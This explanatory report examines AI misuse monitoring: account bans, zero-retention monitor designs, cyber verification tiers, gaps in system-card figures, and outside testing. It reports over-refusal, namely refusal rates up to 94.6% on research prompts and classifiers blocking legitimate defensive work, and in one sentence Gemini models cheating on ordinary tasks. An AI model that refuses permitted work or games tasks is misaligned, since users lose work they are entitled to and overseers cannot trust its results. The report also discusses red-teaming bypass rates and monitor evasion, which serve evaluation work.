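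In the previous half-year, Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts, about an eighth as many. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise or break down the bans by reason. It also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for signing up from an unsupported country, and one person can open many accounts, so the total doesn't show how many people were caught misusing Claude.

Software presumably made most of these decisions, because people can't have reviewed most of the cases with much care. The total averages about 63,000 bans a day, and at two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 260 people working eight hours every day.

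Taking the two totals at face value, about one appeal in nine succeeded. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so this doesn't mean one ban in nine was wrong. Using the table's 0.4% as the error rate would assume that everyone who didn't appeal was rightly banned. If even 1% of the unappealed bans were wrong, Anthropic would have shut out another 110,000 accounts by mistake. It could estimate the real rate by having people review a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

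A user appeals a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic's own Safeguards team reviews the appeal. People banned from consumer plans for violating the Usage Policy can still log in to export their data, so they can at least keep their work if the ban was a mistake.

Anthropic reports the most serious cases to outside organisations. In the same six months, it made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US centre for missing and exploited children. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images without interpreting their content. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that detects new abuse images. Anthropic's September threat report describes operations that include a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents.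 Anthropic says it shared intelligence on these operations with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that OpenAI has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. OpenAI has separately reported more than 200 police referrals in one quarter. These totals measure different things, and a network may contain one account or thousands, so neither number can be compared with Anthropic's ban totals.

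### Customers whose data the company doesn't keep

This kind of review depends on stored records. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for monitoring abuse of its API for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts and responses. Approved business customers can have zero data retention, under which OpenAI discards the content once it has processed the request. A hospital or a bank may need this to meet its legal duties. But a monitor with no record of earlier requests can't detect a pattern that spans many of them.

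With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic at first put detection ahead of these customers and required businesses to accept 30 days of retention, as Axios reported. OpenAI offered an alternative in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to work as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
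2. Automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the customer.
5. A customer who disagrees can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

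The design protects confidentiality by withholding the conversation from the human reviewer. Someone at OpenAI who sees only "hacking, high severity" can't tell a break-in from a bank testing its own defences, so the automated step has to be much more precise than one that only flags conversations for people to read. An honest bank can clear itself by sharing the conversation, but it then gives up the privacy it paid for. Some honest customers will refuse to share, as will criminal ones.

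A customer that stores the records might delete or alter them, and the August announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI would notice. It also doesn't give a recall or false positive rate. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September and planned to begin the rollout that month.

Anthropic has since taken a similar approach with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). The safeguards look for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations remain in the customer's own cloud.

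### Verified security workers

Sebastian van de Meer, who writes a German blog about IT security, was working in Claude Code in September when a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and the older Opus 4.8 took over. A notice said that the safeguards can sometimes flag work unrelated to security. That day he applied for an exemption, which involved an identity check (*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer, 2026).

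Anthropic enlarged this programme the following month and merged it with Project Glasswing, its scheme for organisations that protect critical software. The company acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) that its generally available models "block most cyber work". Approved professionals get classifiers that block less and access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. They apply for one of three tiers, which *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026) lists as Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Separate tiers make sense because an analyst who studies malware doesn't need the same abilities from a model as a consultant hired to break into a client's network.

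An identity check can't show what somebody will do next, so Anthropic continues to monitor members, and organisations generally have to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some customers and models. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. The exchange is especially uncomfortable for consultants, whose conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet. Self-assessment might allow narrower monitoring. According to 凤凰网, an administrator can name an authorised target in the instruction, and Claude then flags only attacks on other targets.

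The obvious complaint is that honest security workers lose time to interrupted sessions, have to prove their identity and give up some confidentiality, while a criminal can switch to another company's model or download one that has no monitor. claudenews adds that the programme makes Anthropic the judge of what counts as responsible security research.

Anthropic replies that the safeguards limit what malicious people can do with its own models, that it is working to reduce false positives for secure coding, and that the programme exists because defenders need the best tools. OpenAI made a similar choice with Daybreak. The threat report supports part of Anthropic's reply, since spyware vendors, criminals and suspected state groups had all tried to use Claude even though other models were available. Blocking them at least forces them to use something else, and how much this helps depends on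 how much worse the alternative is.

The same report says only one case, an attempt at illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The stricter safeguards may have kept attackers away, but Fable was available to the public for only about nine of the roughly 39 weeks the report covers.

The benefit to defenders is also hard to measure. Glasswing partners had verified 129,000 software flaws by October, but claudenews points out that verifying a flaw does not fix it. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* consider repair the real bottleneck. If they are right, giving more people permission to find flaws will help less than the totals suggest until software owners can keep up with repairs.

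## What system cards report and what they omit

Outsiders can't tell how many of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were mistakes, because the company publishes the number of bans and successful appeals but no error rate. System cards have similar gaps for the monitors that act on individual answers. Developers mostly decide for themselves which errors to measure, which examples to use, and what to publish.

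*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The useful standard it proposes is whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. If a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgment. To follow the reasoning about a monitor, a reader needs at least its recall, its false positive rate, a description of the test examples, and some measure of how much gets out before the monitor raises a flag.

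### What the documents cover

According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, Google publishes its full results in safety reports and a summary in each model card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on safeguards against misuse, with separate tests of how much harmful content the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack. The table compares this report with the Anthropic and OpenAI documents from earlier in 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

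| | Anthropic (Fable 5 and 5.1) | OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Argon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of exploit attempts flagged (Fable 5); maximum score on a harmful set (5.1) | Biology and hacking, for prompts and responses | Coverage tests for hacking and CBRN |
| False positive rate | Interruptions of defensive coding, compared between models | None for the monitors; an outside test covers biology | No section in the safeguards chapter |
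| Test set | Undisguised exploit attempts, plus human and automated attacks | Difficult mix of borderline, synthetic and investigated cases | Separate tests for coverage and for attacks |
| Detection delay | Average of 27 turns for Fable 5, not repeated for 5.1 | None beside the recall figures | No section in the safeguards chapter |
| Results with safeguards on | Hacking | Attack tests, though many other scores have safeguards off | Resistance to bypasses |
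| Outside testing | UK AISI, rewards programmes, private companies | UK AISI for GPT-5.6; private companies and SecureBio for Astra | CBRN, hacking and manipulation |
| Errors found after release | Change log, and a separate post on the June bypass | Change log | Section on monitoring after launch |

All three companies give far more space to attacks than to false alarms, which is understandable because a missed attack could be a disaster and a false alarm is usually a nuisance. But a monitor can score well against attacks by blocking a large share of all traffic, as Anthropic's 2024 prototype did when it refused 44%.

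Google's report is also much more detailed than what it published in 2025. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, a governance expert called that year's card "meager" and "worrisome". Google said it would release a fuller report once per model family. The expert objected that versions adapted for a particular use, such as coding, can behave very differently from the original model.

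Later tests support that concern. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated on 18.6% of ordinary tasks and Gemini 4 Neon on 8.0%. Misuse monitors don't check for cheating, but the gap shows that a result for one model may be a poor guide to others in the same family.

xAI organises its cards around the model's behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has chapters on malicious use and loss of control, followed by tests of dangerous abilities in CBRN, hacking and manipulation. The framework behind xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) likewise combines tests of behaviour with safeguards. A refusal rate from a behavioural test can't stand in for a monitor's recall, since it may combine what the model declined with what a filter stopped.

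Meta also drew criticism in 2025, when its card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. It later published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is harder to place in the table because the safeguard it has publicised for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a change to the training data. That safeguard never flags anything, so Moonshot has no recall or detection delay to report for it.

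### Why the figures can't be ranked

If one company reports recall of 95% and another reports 80%, the first company's monitor isn't necessarily better, because the companies may disagree about what counts as harmful. Under OpenAI's policy, blocking a vaccine researcher counts as correct, but a company with a narrower policy would count the same block as an error. A test set of plain requests also produces higher recall than one full of disguised requests, even with the same policy and monitor.

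Giving every model the same prompts solves only part of the problem. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* gave 19 frontier models identical biology research prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A low rate could mean a model is good at recognising harmless research, or that it answers everything. To tell these apart, *RefusalBench* included 15 prompts that every model should refuse. Three models did not refuse any of them reliably enough to pass.

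The provider was the strongest predictor of refusal, with the odds of a refusal about 21 times higher through Anthropic's API than elsewhere. If another service refused 10% of prompts (odds of 1 to 9), odds 21 times higher would mean a refusal rate of about 70%. The estimate is rough because the study covered few models. The multiplier could be anywhere from about 6 to 78, which would put the refusal rate in this example between 39% and 90%.

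Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) had the same safety-policy reason code, which suggests that they came from the service around the model rather than from its weights. A refusal rate therefore depends on how the model is accessed as well as on the model itself, and the same model could refuse far less often through a route with fewer checks.

Companies also count different things. Anthropic has reported false alarms as a share of conversations, of traffic and of sessions, while OpenAI reports recall separately for prompts and responses. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of turns and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 9.5% of sessions that last 20 turns. Two companies with equally accurate monitors could therefore publish rates of 0.5% and 9.5%.

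Attack results have the same problem. Gray Swan reports that 157,308 of the 5.7 million attempts in its public red-teaming succeeded, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, although participants averaged nearly 1,300 attempts each. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, about 94% of people who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once. Some participants presumably gave up early, and skilled attackers probably account for a large share of the successes. The same results could therefore describe a defence that failed on 2.8% of attempts or one that stopped 74% of attackers.

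Percentage changes also need a baseline. Anthropic cut Fable's biology fallbacks by about 85%, but the classifier had previously blocked nearly all of biology. A company that had blocked very little couldn't report such an improvement.

Finally, a score may not include the safeguards. Gemini 4 Neon scored 48.3% on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, with its security filters off, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. Like many of OpenAI's scores, this one measures the model without the product's safeguards.

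### A fuller card, for one image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images. The card reports offline and live results separately and has a section on why precision differs between them. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST isn't disinterested, since it makes free safety software and connected the classifier to one of its tools for the launch. But the card contains information that the cards for chatbots lack.

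The child-protection centre NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases. In the offline test, the testers already know which images show abuse, so they can count how many of those the classifier misses, which they can't do with live uploads.

Live traffic shows how much work the classifier creates for reviewers. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive. The new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, so the abusive share of flagged images would rise from 10% to about 19%. OpenAI's other main result, that a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse, is therefore the same finding expressed differently.

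The most important disclosure is that a classifier detected abuse images of Black children less reliably than those of other children. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that its main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It missed about 38.7% of the images of Black children, two and a half to four times the share it missed in the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test images resemble real ones.

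An average could easily have hidden this. If a tenth of the test images were in the worst group and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, its overall recall would still be about 85%. The same can happen with text. OpenAI's monitors could nearly always miss one kind of dangerous biology request and still have 94.8% recall for biology overall. The card doesn't break the figure down far enough to show whether they do.

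The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and states that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. Three early partners supplied results from their own services, but each result measures something different, which makes even one classifier hard to summarise. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags, which is precision at a strict threshold. Newsroom America reports that one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban, but that measures penalties rather than accuracy. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of sexualised drawings and animations of children, which is recall on one type of image.

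Image classifiers are probably easier to document than monitors for hacking or biology, because what an image shows doesn't depend on who uploaded it, while a request for an exploit may be legitimate from one person and criminal from another. Developers could still report a monitor's offline and live results separately, and list the groups of users and requests for which it works badly.

### Testing from outside

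On 1 December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched the Safety Index, which gives every model the same set of requests. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common bypass techniques. The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, self-harm, the sexual abuse of children, and CBRN weapons and explosives. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and political preference for now because the right response to them is a matter of judgment.

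Each model gets one score that combines its refusal rate on harmful requests with its compliance rate on harmless requests of the same type. Refusals have more weight. This stops a model from reaching the top by refusing everything, but very different models can still tie. Assume that the score is an ordinary average with 70% of the weight on refusals (an invented weight):

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
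|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 84.5 |
| Model B | 80% | 95% | 84.5 |

Somebody choosing between Model A and Model B needs the two rates more than the score, because Model A would infuriate a hospital or a security company and Model B would answer one in five harmful requests.

Artificial Analysis separates blocks by the API from refusals by the model. Testers can often recognise a block from the reason code in the API's reply, but not if the service replaces the blocked answer with a normal-looking apology, as Doubao's app did.

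Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own APIs and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. It chose this setup to reflect what a motivated attacker could do. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it isn't a comparison of training. Suppose that a closed model and an open one each refuse 70% of harmful requests, and that the closed model's API blocks 80% of what the model would have answered. The closed product then stops 94%:

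0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.94

The 24-point gap comes entirely from the monitor.

Gray Swan runs a larger set of tests and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its results for three models released in November 2026 include:

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

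One tester set the questions and the standard, so these numbers can be compared with each other, unlike those in system cards. On chemical weapons, Neon failed about four times as often as Astra. The table doesn't cover harmless requests, so part of Astra's lead could come from greater caution. That is a real possibility because SecureBio found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused more dangerous biology requests than its predecessor but also more harmless ones.

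*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst on a new tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. This is unsurprising if the closed models were tested with their providers' safeguards in place, and the result doesn't show how much of the gap is due to differences in the models' own training.

Someone testing a model through an API can't observe much of what happens after it answers. Anthropic's nightly review of flags and OpenAI's checks across conversations might catch an attacker whose individual requests all succeeded. A tester also can't learn how often a monitor interrupts real customers, since that depends on what those customers ask. Testing may even change the result, because OpenAI can apply a stricter policy to accounts it considers higher risk, and an account that sends thousands of dangerous requests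 could easily be one of them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes a similarly named but different assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an independent panel grades companies on a set of indicators. The panel can consider policies and governance that no API test would reveal, but it depends heavily on what the companies disclose.

### Who should get the missing figures

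The main argument for withholding detail is that publishing it would help attackers. OpenAI gives this reason for summarising its safeguards report in the GPT-5.6 card. The argument is strong for working bypasses, exact thresholds, and lists of subjects that a monitor handles badly. Publishing test questions is also a problem because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent this.

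The argument is much weaker for false positives. Knowing that a monitor wrongly blocks 2% of chemistry questions is very useful to a university deciding whether to buy the product, and it gives an attacker almost no help. For overall recall, the strength of the argument is somewhere in between. Attackers can use recall to estimate roughly how many attempts they may need, but they can also find that out by trying, and the figure doesn't help them work out what to write.

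Companies have other reasons not to publish this information. Rodriguez and colleagues think fear of criticism, or even liability, is a major obstacle inside companies. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers" in which each developer would rather let another publish results first, because these classifiers are hard to evaluate and the law restricts who may handle the images. Going first can also make a company look bad. For example, readers now know about the racial gap in OpenAI's classifier but can't compare it with the gaps in competing products. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, so buyers have little power to demand better documentation.

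ROOST's review tool has a place for a model card beside every outside classifier, and that place stays empty if the developer hasn't written one, so users can see that it's missing. A shared format for chatbot monitors could do the same, with fields for the false positive rate and the detection delay that stay blank if the developer doesn't report them.

Regulators and evaluators could also see details that would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI records its risk assessments in a model report, along with its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company also reports serious incidents to the authorities when the law requires.

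For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It won't consider one necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. With new models arriving as frequently as they did in the autumn of 2026, the last exception could apply often. OpenAI also says it will update a report if something, such as a serious incident, materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable.

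None of this is likely to produce better figures on false alarms. The framework concerns severe harm, which it defines to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A monitor that wrongly blocks many chemists doesn't make such an incident more likely. China's standard does limit wrongful refusals by the model to 5%, although companies write their own test questions.

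The framework also says only that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. When companies do bring in evaluators, the terms affect what the results mean. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave outside testers API access with settings that prevented the company from storing their prompts. This protects the test, because a company that kept the prompts could fix those particular failures and leave similar ones unfixed. UK AISI worked with an early snapshot of the model, so its findings might not have fully applied to the version customers received.

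An evaluator with confidential access to several companies' monitors could make them much easier to compare by running the same harmful and harmless requests through each one. It could then publish each monitor's recall and false positive rate by broad subject without releasing the requests. Companies would object, with some justification, that their policies differ, so the evaluator would also need to report which requests each company meant to allow.

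### Models that anyone can run

Disclosure about monitors matters less for open-weight models, because the developer can't make anyone use its monitors. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without a classifier, an account or a log. Many people instead use the model through a hosting company. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) covers 103 such services for six open models, including Meta's Muse Spark Open, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It found that 24 of the services were measurably less accurate than the same weights run on Artificial Analysis' own machines. Hosts can change how well a model works, and they also decide what checks to put around it, so the developer's system card can't describe the safeguards on all 103 services.

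Developers of open models therefore have to build safeguards into the weights. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, The Next Web reported in October 2026, and released the weights the following month. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering took away about a sixth of the improvement on that test.

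The small effect is plausible because a model that understands programs well can work out much of how to attack them from ordinary code. Leaving the material out of training still provides protection that, unlike a monitor, a user can't switch off with a setting. Someone with enough skill and computing power could perhaps recover the lost ability by training the model further on the missing material.

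The removal also affects everyone equally. OpenAI can let an approved defender build exploits with Astra because the ability is still in the model. To restore the missing knowledge for a verified hospital security team, Moonshot would have to train and distribute another version, and if it released the new weights openly, attackers could download them too.
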